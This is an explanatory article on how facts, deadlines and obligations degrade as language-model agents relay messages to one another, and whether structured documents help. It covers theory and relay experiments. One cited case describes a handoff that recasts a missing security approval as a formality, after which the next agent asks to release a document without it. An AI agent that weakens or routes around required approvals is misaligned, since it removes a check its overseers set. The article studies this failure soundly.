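# Information loss in messages between language-model agents, and structured documents as a remedy

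## How language-model agents hand work to one another

Software built on large language models often divides a task among several agents. One agent might write a plan and another carry it out, working mainly from the written plan. Details can drop out or change at each step, as they do when people whisper a sentence around a circle in the telephone game. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, and argues that agents should for this reason exchange documents and diagrams with a fixed structure instead of chatting.

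A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An agent is such a model running in a loop, where it checks the state of a task, decides on a step, takes it and checks again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool might be a web search or a program that runs code. Designers usually also give each agent a role and instructions, and sometimes a memory, as *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* defines a multi-agent system as one that runs several of these models in separate conversations and coordinates them through code. Because the conversations are separate, what one agent has learned reaches another only if something passes it on.

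### Why the work travels as text

A model can draw only on what it learned in training and on its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text the model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. The window is measured in tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest current models, has a window of one million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages.

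A single agent is enough for many jobs. One reason to split work among several is that models find and use information less reliably as the context window fills. Anthropic attributes this partly to the transformer, the design behind these models, which relates every token to every other. A text of *n* tokens has *n*² such pairs, so doubling the length quadruples the number of relationships the model has to capture. Training texts also tend to be short, so models have less practice with long ones. The decline is gradual and varies from model to model. Splitting a task also lets agents work at the same time, and each can have the tools and instructions that suit its part. However, in Anthropic's tests, systems of several agents typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, partly because agents had to summarise their results for one another.

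An agent that starts with a fresh context window has only the information placed in it. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a helper normally receives none of the main agent's conversation. The main agent writes it a prompt, which must include any file path, error message or earlier decision the helper needs. The helper returns only its final message, so it may work through tens of thousands of tokens and send back a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The toolkit also offers a "fork", a helper that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far.

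Much of this loss is deliberate. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent diagnosing a technical fault that needs to look up an order. The full order history would add more than 2,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text to the agent's context window, so a helper reads the history and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. This loss becomes a problem when the helper drops something that a later agent turns out to need, because the later agent never saw the original and may have no way to tell that anything is missing.

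A handoff is the point where one agent's written output becomes what the next agent works from, and a hop is one handoff in a series. A relay chain is a series in which each agent sees only the previous agent's message. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) measures loss in relay chains of six hops. The agent at hop 1 reads the original brief and restates it, the agent at hop 2 reads only that version, and so on. Some software uses the word "handoff" differently. In OpenAI's *Handoffs*, it means a transfer of control, such as from an agent that sorts customer requests to one that handles refunds. The new agent sees the entire previous conversation by default, so nothing is retold unless the developer filters or condenses the history.

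### Three common arrangements

The number of handoffs a piece of information goes through depends on how the designer connects the agents. Microsoft's Agent Framework includes several ready-made patterns, such as a fixed sequence, a manager with specialists, and a group chat.

In a pipeline, agents with different roles work one after another. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) organises software development this way, moving from design to coding to testing. Two agents discuss each subtask until they agree, and only the agreed solution goes forward to the next phase. Qian and colleagues chose this because the models of the time could not hold the full history of every conversation, and because they wanted to avoid overloading the agents. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes a more recent pipeline for engineering simulations. One agent writes a problem specification, a second turns it into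 a plan, and a third executes the plan without receiving the specification. A human engineer approves both documents, which matters because the third agent has no other text in which to find a requirement that the plan leaves out.

In another arrangement, a lead agent divides a task among helpers and combines their results. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that arrangements with a central agent are the most common in deployed systems on one platform. The risk is that information one helper needs from another will be lost on its way through the lead. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which one helper looks for security holes and another examines the overall design. If the security helper finds a flaw in the login system that affects the design, the lead has to notice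 that the finding is relevant and pass it on to the design helper. Anthropic reports that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs, but gives no figures.

In a group conversation, agents read and write in one shared place. In August 2026, Anthropic set this up with 45 agents, which searched 15 open-source software projects for vulnerabilities, coordinated on a forum and reviewed each other's findings. The shared place can also be a database. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that a team of 1,000 agents used one to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. As long as every agent can read the whole record, none has to relay what another wrote. But a large team can write more than fits in one agent's context window, and an agent that reads only a summary or selection of the record again depends on someone else's account of it.

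### One brief, retold

An invented brief will make the possible losses concrete. It contains the sorts of detail that Zeng put into his test briefs, such as owners, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions:

> The service moves from port 8080 to port 9090 within five days. Dana owns the job. Do not roll back the database schema. Security must approve before release.

(A port is the numbered address at which a program listens for connections. A database schema is the layout of a database's tables, and rolling it back means restoring an earlier layout.) Suppose that one agent rewrites this brief for a second, and the second rewrites it for a third. After those two hops the third agent might receive this, also invented:

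> Dana is moving the service to port 9090 and has about a week for it. There will be a short maintenance window at the weekend. Do not roll back the database schema. Security would like to look at the release, so let them know when it ships.

The note reads well, but only half of it is right. It correctly includes Dana, the new port and the ban on rolling back the schema. The old port is an omission, so an agent that must find every setting still pointing to the old address no longer knows which number to search for. Changing "five days" to "about a week" is an alteration that could make the job late. The maintenance window is an addition. Nobody planned one, but the third agent may now announce it to customers.

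The change to the security approval is harder to spot. The original brief forbids release until security agrees, so the approval is a binding condition, a requirement that rules out an action until somebody meets it. The retelling still mentions security and its interest in the release, but the third agent may now ship first and tell security afterwards. This is weakening, and it can happen in small steps. If the first agent wrote that security "should review" the release, the second could not have known that "should" had replaced "must".

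Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, describe a case in which a reviewing agent finds that a document may not leave the company because a security approval is missing. The handoff mentions the approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway. Sun and colleagues distinguish between preserving information in a handoff and preserving its role in directing what happens next. A check that only looked for the word "approval" would pass this handoff.

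The same brief could also be sent as a record. A message schema lists the fields that every message must fill and the kind of content each field takes. It is unrelated to the layout of the database in the example. One of the formats Zeng tested has six fields, which the brief fills as follows.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Move service to new port |
| People | Owner: Dana |
| Quantities | Old port: 8080; new port: 9090 |
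| Constraints | Finish within five days |
| Dependencies | Security must approve before release |
| Prohibitions | Do not roll back the database schema |

This might help because each fact has a place, the next agent can copy an entry instead of composing a new sentence, and a simple program can reject a message that leaves a field empty. But the same program would catch few of the errors in the retelling. If the old port went missing, the quantities field would still contain the new one. "About a week" is a valid constraint, and "inform security of the release" would fill the dependencies field. Only experiments can show whether agents make fewer of these errors when they fill in fields.

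### The telephone-game argument

People who build these systems had their own reasons to complain of a telephone game. Anthropic uses the phrase for teams of agents divided by type of work, and reports an experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer in which the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Its advice is to have fewer handoffs, by giving one agent all the work that depends on the same background. Hong and colleagues kept the division into roles and changed the messages. In their account, the structured documents "contain all necessary information, preventing irrelevant or missing content". Taken together with the analogy, that amounts to three claims:

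1. Free-form messages, meaning natural-language text with no required fields, order or format, lose information that the task needs.
2. The loss grows with each exchange.
3. Structured documents prevent it.

Messages might lose a good deal at the first rewriting and almost nothing afterwards, in which case a long chain would be little worse than a short one. To find out, an experimenter has to compare the message with the original facts after every hop, not just at the end. Structure might slow the loss without stopping it, or stop one kind of loss but not another. Testing that requires using the same facts and models and changing only the format. The claim about "irrelevant or missing content" applies most directly to additions and omissions. It leaves open whether a deadline might change, or whether an approval might still be mentioned but no longer be required before work proceeds.

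Hong and colleagues contrast documents with dialogue, but dialogue and structured documents differ in two ways: whether the receiver can ask questions and whether the message has fixed fields. These properties can vary independently, since two agents can question each other about a form, and an ordinary memo has no fixed fields. If a team of agents does better with structured documents than with chat, the improvement may come from the fields or from ending the back-and-forth.

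Qian and colleagues designed ChatDev so that an agent receiving an instruction can request details before it answers, such as the exact name of outside software that the code depends on. In the invented example, an agent told that Dana has "about a week" could ask for the date. It would have less reason to ask about security, since that sentence seems complete. If it did ask, the previous agent in a relay chain could answer only from the version it had received.

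## How much a chain of messages can lose

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a limit on how well a team of agents can decide when some of them work only from messages. The theorem holds for any model and any message format, but it gives only the best a team could do. They also found that accuracy fell very sharply when a model answered exam questions through a relay, though much of the fall probably came from the instructions they gave the agents.

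### Why a later agent cannot restore what is missing

Suppose a decision has a right answer, *Y*, which nobody can see directly. The agents have evidence about *Y*. One of them writes a message, *M*, from that evidence, and the last agent has to decide from *M* alone. In the invented brief about moving a service to a new port, *Y* might be whether the release needs security's approval. The evidence is the original brief, and *M* is the note that reaches the third agent.

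If the note leaves out the approval, the third agent cannot tell whether the brief required one. Rereading the note, thinking for longer, or consulting another agent that has read the same note will not recover the missing sentence. The model's training helps only a little. The model may recognise that port 90900 is a mistake, because port numbers stop at 65,535, but it cannot know which number was in the brief.

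Ao and colleagues prove the general version, which covers any network of agents in which messages flow only forward. On average, such a network cannot decide better than a single ideal decision-maker who sees all the evidence that enters the network. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a simple proof. The single decision-maker could imitate the team by writing the same message from the evidence and then applying the last agent's rule to it, and would then make errors exactly as often as the team does. Since the single decision-maker can also use the evidence directly, its best result must be at least as good. This is an application of the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about whatever produced the signal.

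The limit changes only when new evidence enters. An agent can get information that did not pass through *M* by opening the original brief, running a test or asking Dana, but not by rereading *M* to criticise its own work. Ao and colleagues wrote four-choice questions about 200 fictional entities, which no model could have learned about in training. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini answered 82.7% correctly with a lookup tool and 24.3% without one, which is about the score expected from guessing. On 200 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, access to Wikipedia did not help, presumably because the model's training had already covered most of what it could look up. The model scored 87.2% with access and 90.7% without.

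A team may still outperform a single agent, because the theorem assumes an ideal reader and real models use long contexts imperfectly. Tran and Kiela represent this by supposing that the single agent works from a degraded copy of the evidence. A team still cannot do better than an ideal reader of the full evidence, but the theorem doesn't rule out its doing better than an agent with the degraded copy. In their experiments on questions that need several steps of reasoning, single agents and teams had the same total number of reasoning tokens. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning. *PACE* (2026), another analysis of when extra agents help, adds that a team can get round the limit when a task requires separate contexts or external tools running in parallel.

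### Measuring the loss in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A yes/no fact with even odds carries one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely answers carries two. Mutual information is the amount by which reading *M* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, on average:

> I(*Y*; *M*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *M*)

Here H(*Y*) is the uncertainty before reading the message, and H(*Y* | *M*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. H is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all possible answers, where *p* is the probability of each answer. If half of all briefs require an approval, and the note always contains the correct answer for this one, the mutual information is one bit. If nothing in the note relates to the approval, the mutual information is zero, however long the note is.

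Only information about *Y* counts, so the helper that condenses a customer's order history may lose nothing if its summary contains everything the decision depends on. The same summary could be useless for a different decision.

Ao and colleagues use logarithmic loss, among other scores, to connect information with the quality of decisions. The last agent gives a probability for each possible answer, and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one. The penalty is zero if the agent was certain and right, one bit if it gave the right answer a 50% chance, and three bits if it gave it 12.5%. If the agent makes the best possible use of *M*, its average penalty is exactly H(*Y* | *M*).

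Now let *M*₀ be the evidence and *M*₁ to *M*ₙ the messages after each hop of a relay chain. The extra penalty for deciding from the last message instead of the evidence is a sum with one term per hop:

> Total loss = I(*Y*; *M*₀ | *M*₁) + I(*Y*; *M*₁ | *M*₂) + … + I(*Y*; *M*ₙ₋₁ | *M*ₙ)

The term for hop *k*, I(*Y*; *M*ₖ₋₁ | *M*ₖ), is how much more a reader who has the new message could learn about *Y* from the old one. Each agent writes its message from the previous one alone, so a reader who has the old message learns nothing more about *Y* from the new one. The term for hop *k* therefore equals the rise in uncertainty about *Y* at that hop, H(*Y* | *M*ₖ) − H(*Y* | *M*ₖ₋₁), and these rises add up to the total loss.

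Each term is zero or positive, so a later hop cannot make up for what an earlier hop lost, but the formula does not imply that the loss grows with each exchange. Ao and colleagues point out that even a short chain can do great damage if one message compresses the evidence badly.

The formula describes an ideal reader, but calculations of this kind can closely predict the loss in real models. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) calculated the same kind of loss for agents that reported probabilities instead of their evidence. With Qwen3.5-27B, the measured loss was within about 0.03 bits of the prediction in all nine settings.

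### Five hops at a steady rate

Suppose each hop in a chain of messages keeps a given fact with probability 0.9 and otherwise drops it for good. After five hops, the probability that the fact remains is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A brief that began with twelve facts would arrive with about seven on average.

Suppose instead that the message answers a yes/no question, such as whether the release needs approval, and that each hop reverses the answer with probability 0.1. Every message now looks complete. Two reversals cancel out, so after two hops the answer is wrong only if exactly one hop reversed it, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. After five hops it is wrong about 34% of the time. If yes and no were equally likely at the start, the information left is one bit minus the uncertainty that this error rate creates.

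| After | Bits left if each hop drops the fact 10% of the time | Chance that the fact is wrong if each hop reverses it 10% of the time | Bits left after the reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hop | 0.90 | 10% | 0.53 |
| 2 hops | 0.81 | 18% | 0.32 |
| 5 hops | 0.59 | 34% | 0.08 |

The reversals also illustrate the additive formula. The five hops lose about 0.47, 0.21, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.05 bits, which add up to the 0.92 bits missing at the end. The error rate is the same at every hop, but the loss shrinks because the later reversals act on a fact that is already unreliable.

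Reversing facts does far more damage than dropping them at the same rate. The figures for dropped facts apply only if the reader can see that something is missing. An agent that sees the approval question is unanswered can ask, but one that finds no mention of approval may conclude that the release does not need it, and then the omission does the same harm as a reversal. A required approval field would expose the gap only if the agent filling in the form left it empty instead of guessing.

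Both examples assume that every hop has the same error rate and that the errors are independent, but the theorem requires neither. If the first agent drops 10% of the facts and all later agents copy faithfully, 90% survive whether the chain has five hops or fifty. Zeng found that some chains barely changed after the first message while others kept deteriorating, depending on the model and the format.

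*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that make a series of calls to outside tools, and scores the error in each response from 0 to 1. In its experiments with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the total error grew at a constant rate. The paper also proves that, if the influence of one response on later ones fades exponentially, the total error over *T* calls grows at most in proportion to *T*, and usually stays within a margin of its expected value that grows only with the square root of *T*. The proof does not establish a constant rate, because any *T* scores of at most 1 add up to at most *T*. It is also hard to infer from the total how much of a brief would survive a relay, because the total adds up errors in separate responses, whereas a relay carries a single set of facts from message to message.

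### What a better format would have to preserve

Ao and colleagues also prove that if all the agents work from the same evidence and the last message has a maximum size, the best possible network does exactly as well as the best possible single message of that size. This suggests that the agents' roles affect information loss only through the messages they produce.

By the same reasoning, Ao and colleagues show only that a structured message is at least as good as a free-form one when it "Blackwell-dominates" the free-form message. The term, named after the statistician David Blackwell, means roughly that someone could produce the free-form message from the structured one without looking at the evidence again. For example, someone could write "Dana is moving the service to a new port" from a record that lists the old port, the new port and the owner, but couldn't recover the port numbers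 from that sentence. However, a prose note might also explain why security is worried about the release, which the six-field form from the earlier example has no field for. In that case neither message dominates the other, and the better one depends on what the next agent has to decide.

How much is lost also depends on whether the next agent can return to the source. In a November 2026 revision of their paper, Ao and colleagues study coordinators that can open the original records but incur a penalty for doing so. One of their formulas can be illustrated with a coordinator that needs a spare part, of any kind, and must name the part it is ordering. A hundred agents each check one supplier, which has no part 90% of the time and otherwise has one of 100 equally likely parts. Each agent may send back only a single yes or no.

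If "yes" means "this supplier has part 17", the coordinator can order immediately about 10% of the time. No other one-bit message gives it a better chance. Usually every agent answers "no" and the coordinator has to search. On average it opens about nine records. If "yes" means "this supplier has some part", the coordinator can almost never order immediately, because it does not know which part the supplier has, but it only needs to open one record to find out. Both messages have the same one-bit format and differ only in which fact the agents report. The message that is better for ordering immediately is much worse when the coordinator can look things up.

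Mutual information is hard to calculate for real text, but *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to estimate a closely related quantity. In the systems it studies, one model summarizes a long document with a particular question in mind, and another model answers the question from the summary. The method compares the summary's probability given its own document with its average probability across all the documents in the sample, so a summary that could only have come from one document scores high.

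By this measure, larger models wrote summaries that were both shorter and more informative. Improving the writer also helped much more than improving the reader. On questions about patients' medical records, increasing the writer from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%, while increasing the reader from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by 12%. This fits the theorem, since even an excellent reader cannot use information the summary lacks. An important weakness of the estimate is that it measures information about the document rather than about the right answer. A summary could clearly identify its patient and still omit the one test result needed to answer the question. Of the errors He and colleagues examined in the summaries, 36.3% involved a wrong answer, 33.3% no answer, and 30.4% missing details.

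### Exam questions through a relay

Ao and colleagues tested their theory on the 200 MMLU questions. A single agent was given each question and its four choices and answered directly. In the relays, only the first agent was given the question and choices, and each later agent received only the previous agent's prose. All the agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini.

| Arrangement | Handoffs | Correct answers |
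|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0 | 90.7% |
| Relay of two agents | 1 | 41.2% |
| Relay of three agents | 2 | 43.5% |
| Relay of five agents | 4 | 22.5% |

The reasoning model o4-mini had a similar drop, from 89.9% for one agent to 37.0% for a relay of three. Guessing would give about 25%.

These figures do not fit a constant rate of loss, since almost three quarters of the total fall happened at the first handoff. If the second handoff had been equally destructive, the relay of three agents would have scored about 29% instead of 43.5%. The small rise between two and three agents does not contradict the theorem, because the relays divided the work differently and the longer one was not just the shorter one with an extra handoff. The theorem also concerns the best possible use of each message, which real models may not make.

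The five-agent score is slightly below chance, but the difference is probably not meaningful. The published margin of 1.8 percentage points assumes the 1,993 runs are independent, although they cover only 200 questions. If the last agent had no information about the answer and tended to favour certain answer letters, it could easily score a little under 25%.

The instructions explain the collapse better than the number of agents does. The first agent had to describe, in two or three paragraphs, what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge were relevant. Its published prompt included the sentence "Do NOT answer the question" and did not include an instruction to copy out the question or the choices. In the relay of three, the second agent reasoned through the choices from this description, and the third picked a letter based on the second agent's reasoning.

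If a question asked in which year two countries signed a treaty and gave four dates as choices, the first agent could reasonably describe it as a test of European diplomatic history that requires recalling when the treaty was signed. The second agent might know the date and still not know whether it was choice A or choice C. Only the first agent had the information needed to answer, and it had been told not to. Zeng, whose agents had to restate the complete message at every hop, likewise attributes the collapse to stages that transform the content rather than to relaying itself.

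Ao and colleagues also compared two message formats, using relays of three agents and a subset of 50 questions. In one relay, the agents passed on prose, as before. In the other, the first agent read the question and wrote its probabilities for A, B, C and D, and the last agent chose the letter with the highest probability. The relay using probabilities answered 75.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.1% for the prose relay. Ao and colleagues conclude that the more structured message preserved more of the information needed for the decision.

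That is a fair description of the two messages, but it does not show that structure made the difference. A list of four probabilities is already an answer, whereas the first agent in the prose relay was not allowed to give one. If it had been allowed to write "the answer is probably C", the prose relay might have done just as well. To isolate the effect of format, both first agents would need the same job, either answering (one in a sentence, the other in numbers) or passing on the full question. Even then, the result might not extend to teams in which each agent holds a different part of the evidence. Chu and Shen show that in such teams, probabilities alone can leave out something essential.

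The gap between 75.2% and the single agent's 90.7% also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by relaying probabilities. The 50 questions were evidently easier for the prose relay of three, which scored 58.1% on them but 43.5% on all 200. And the single agent had instructions to think step by step, while the prompt for probabilities asked for only four numbers, so some of the missing accuracy may reflect the lack of reasoning before the first message.

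Finally, Ao and colleagues looked for the mechanism their theory describes. They took the probabilities the model assigned to the four answer letters, once with direct access to the question and once at the end of the relay, and measured how far the two sets diverged. Questions with a larger divergence also had a larger drop in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.72 for relays of three agents and 0.44 for relays of five. This is only weak support for the theory, because accuracy falls almost by definition when probability moves away from the right letter, whether the cause is a lost fact, an unhelpful instruction or a mistake by the last agent.

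## How text changes when models retell it

The agents in the exam-question relay had different jobs, so it is hard to tell how much damage the retelling did by itself. Psychologists isolate retelling with a transmission chain, a relay in which everyone has the same task, such as retelling a story. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932, using material that ranged from Native American folk tales to descriptions of sporting events. His participants lost detail, and how well they remembered a text depended on what they already knew. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2025), which studies loops between text and image models, describes three kinds of change in human chains. Levelling simplifies the content, sharpening emphasises particular details, and assimilation makes the content fit what people already believe.

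Bartlett's participants worked from memory, whereas a language model has the whole previous version in its context window and could copy it word for word. It therefore loses information only when it rewrites the text, and how much it rewrites depends heavily on the instruction.

### Drift towards what the members expect

The end point of a chain is predictable under certain conditions. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) derived it in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, a study of how languages change between generations. In their model of iterated learning, each learner hears examples from the previous learner, infers which language produced them, and speaks that language to the next learner.

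Their simplest case has two languages, but it applies equally well to two wordings. Suppose a brief can state either that security "must" approve a release or that it "should". Each hop changes "must" to "should" with probability *a*, and "should" to "must" with probability *b*. After many hops, the proportion of chains that contain "must" is:

> P("must") = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.05, the proportion is 20%. The original wording does not appear in the formula because it matters only in the early hops. After five hops, a brief that began with "must" has a 39% chance of containing "must", compared with 15% for one that began with "should". After ten hops, the chances are 25% and 19%, so a reader can infer very little about what the first author wrote.

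To find out what determines *a* and *b*, Griffiths and Kalish assume that learners follow Bayes' rule. A learner starts with a prior probability P(*h*) for each hypothesis *h*. The higher the prior, the less evidence the learner needs before adopting that hypothesis. After seeing data *d*, the learner updates the prior to a posterior probability P(*h* | *d*) and picks a hypothesis at random with those probabilities. Now suppose that, across many chains, the hypotheses already occur in the same proportions as the prior. The data then occur with exactly the probabilities P(*d*) that the learners would predict, and the next learners choose hypothesis *h* with probability:

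> Σ P(*h* | *d*) P(*d*) = P(*h*), summed over all possible data *d*

The prior passes through a hop unchanged. Any other distribution moves towards it, provided that the chain can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other. Griffiths and Kalish's intuitive explanation is that the first learner's data enter the chain once, while the prior affects every step. *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007) confirmed the prediction in an experiment in which people learned mathematical functions in a chain.

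A language model may not behave like these learners. If learners always choose the most probable hypothesis, the outcome also depends on how much data passes between them and how accurate it is. If they copy without error, nothing changes along the chain. The theory suggests that if a task brief drifts, it will drift towards the way such notes usually read, but it does not predict whether the brief will drift or how fast.

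### Open-ended tasks and stable states

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for this kind of convergence in language models, without assuming that the models have priors. They took 20 human-written scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments, and passed each through chains of 50 rewritings. They used six models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o-mini, all far weaker than current ones. In each chain, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. They ran every combination of text, model and task five times, for a total of 1,800 chains. At each step, software scored the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

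An attractor is a value that texts approach wherever they start. To find one, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the final score from the initial score. Suppose the final length is 200 characters plus half the initial length. A text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 700, and one of 200 would grow to 300. Another 50 rewritings would bring them to 550 and 350, and both would keep approaching 400, the length that the formula leaves unchanged. For a line with intercept *I* and slope *s*, the attractor is at *I* / (1 − *s*). Its strength is 1 − |*s*|, so a strength of 1 means that the initial score has no influence on the final score.

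Attractors were stronger in tasks that gave the model more freedom. On this scale from 0 to 1, they were 0.22 to 0.42 stronger for continuing a text than for rephrasing it. Since these tasks differ in other ways too, Perez and colleagues also asked Llama 3 8B to rewrite texts with changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical". Attractors again became stronger as the permitted changes grew, except for length, which the instruction did not really constrain. Attractor strength also varied by model, and was lower in Llama 3 70B than in the smaller Llama 3 8B.

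One starting text was an angry message to someone who had accused the writer of lying and sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 continued it 50 times, it had become a tribute to a dead friend. When the model instead rephrased the message 50 times, it remained a complaint about the same behaviour, but it was politer and no longer included the sneering remarks quoted in the original. The rephrasing also changed the facts, announcing the end of a friendship when the original had insisted that the recipient was no friend of the writer.

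The four scores might not register that change, since a brief could keep its length, tone and reading level while every number in it changed. The findings that carry over to agents are that the instruction affects how a text changes and that testing only one hop can mislead. When told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic texts than Llama 3 8B after the first step, but by the ninth Llama's were much less toxic.

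### Translating there and back

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, checked facts more directly. They had models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 documents each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news, and instructed the models to preserve all the original meaning. One news sentence changed as follows when Llama translated it into Thai and back.

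| Round trips | Whom or what the sentence is about | What the 50,000 refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver, who receives a fine after his load falls off | The value of the car it wrote off, in pounds |
| 2 | The same driver | The most the car could be worth, in pounds |
| 10 | A bus, which receives a fine | The fine, in dollars |
| 50 | A bus, which receives compensation | The compensation, in dollars |
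| 100 | A small car, which receives compensation | The compensation, in dollars |

The number 50,000 was still in the text after every round trip, so a program that searched for it would have found nothing wrong. The equivalent error in a task brief would be to keep both port numbers but swap which is old and which is new.

Mohamed and colleagues measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits each new version into separate statements and has a judge model, here Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check them against the original. This catches alterations and additions but not omissions, so a version that dropped half the facts and kept the rest intact could still get a perfect score.

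The rate of distortion depended heavily on the language. On news articles, accuracy fell on average more than four times as steeply through Thai as through French with Llama, and more than five times as steeply with Mistral. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had seen less of some languages in training. In chains that used a mixture of models and went through French, Thai, Chinese and German on every round, accuracy fell to 5.4% after ten rounds and only slightly further, to 4%, after a hundred. When models rephrased 30 news articles in English, however, accuracy fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rewritings.

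In tests with Llama on 30 news articles, two simple measures slowed the distortion. One was to lower the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. With the temperature near zero, accuracy in English–French chains dipped during the first two round trips and then stayed roughly level, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. The leveling off makes sense because a model with almost no randomness will keep returning the same text once a round trip has left it unchanged.

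Mohamed and colleagues give an example about UEFA, European football's governing body. After 100 round trips at a temperature near zero, the text said that UEFA had fined the English and Irish football associations because people booed the national anthems before a match. At 0.75, it said the fines were because the anthems themselves were offensive. At 1, it mentioned only "incidents" before the match.

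The other measure was a stricter prompt. The strictest of three, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail, preserved the most. The messages were still ordinary prose, so some of the loss in free-form messages may come from loose instructions. If so, a few extra words in the prompt could reduce it without a structured document.

### What survives a hundred summaries

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran 100-hop chains with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated each chain 100 times. Every agent received the same request: "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." An agent that left out a detail was therefore following its instructions, so the results mostly show which parts the model treated as important. They are still useful because many working agents have to condense what they pass on.

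The first of Ghafouri and Ferrara's five studies used an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. After each hop, they checked for 26 facts and phrases from the article. About two-thirds disappeared within the first 20 hops, and then the number barely changed. On average, 8.8 remained at the end, in a text of about 50 words. At the initial rate of loss, essentially none would have been left by hop 100.

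The kinds of content had very different half-lives, meaning the number of hops by which half of the items had disappeared.

| Content | Share left after 100 hops | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Place name | 100% | Over 100 hops |
| Organisation, sum of money, quantities | 50% or more | Over 100 hops |
| People's names, dates, vote count | 25–50% | 7–57 hops |
| Percentages, quotations, duration | Under 25% | 1–3 hops |
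| Claims and hedges | Under 25% | 1 hop |

Here a claim is an argument, such as a councilman's view that the timetable was unrealistic, and a hedge is a phrase such as "likely to increase". Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that tentative statements sound certain by the end of the chain. That would be dangerous in a brief, because if "the old port is probably unused" became "the old port is unused", an agent might shut the port down without checking. However, the counts don't show how often a statement remained after its hedge was lost. Claims disappeared as fast as hedges, so the two may often have been lost together.

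The low survival of durations also gives little reason to worry about a brief with a five-day deadline. The article contained only one duration, "over the next two years", and also gave a completion date, so dropping the duration lost little information.

Averages for a category can also hide the loss of a particular fact. Ghafouri and Ferrara gave people either the original article or a version from the end of the chain, and asked four factual questions. Readers of the original answered 81% correctly, and readers of the retold version answered 42% correctly. Quantities had survived well as a category, yet only 2% of those who read the retold version knew how many jobs the project would create, and only 1% could identify the councilman who had voted against it.

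The final texts did much better on another common measure, embedding similarity, still scoring about 0.78 against the original. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content have similar numbers. A short note about the library project can score well with two-thirds of the tracked details missing because it is on the same subject as the full article. A weakened approval requirement might not show up in the score for the same reason.

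When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked a final agent to write up the message for a human reader, the average number of facts went from 8.7 to 8.8. The write-up did not recover the facts lost along the chain, which is consistent with the data processing inequality.

### Certainty, disagreement and tone

To study certainty, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight. In the most cautious version, the link was speculative, and in the boldest it was a "biological certainty". The versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 for assertiveness on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 hops, they all scored close to 4.4, and the range had shrunk by 87.5%.

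This resembles the drift towards a prior, but the content may have drifted as well as the wording. The boldest version includes the false claim that sweeteners have eliminated the need for sugar, so some of the toning down may have been correction. The model was presumably trained on a lot of text about sweeteners, and both the cautious and the bold versions may have moved towards the views in that text. The model would have no such knowledge of whether Dana's old port is still in use.

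The scale also measures confidence in factual claims, whereas many of the important words in a brief express obligation. The sweetener texts cannot show whether obligations drift in the same way, but if they do, "must approve" and "may want to look at" could both become "should review".

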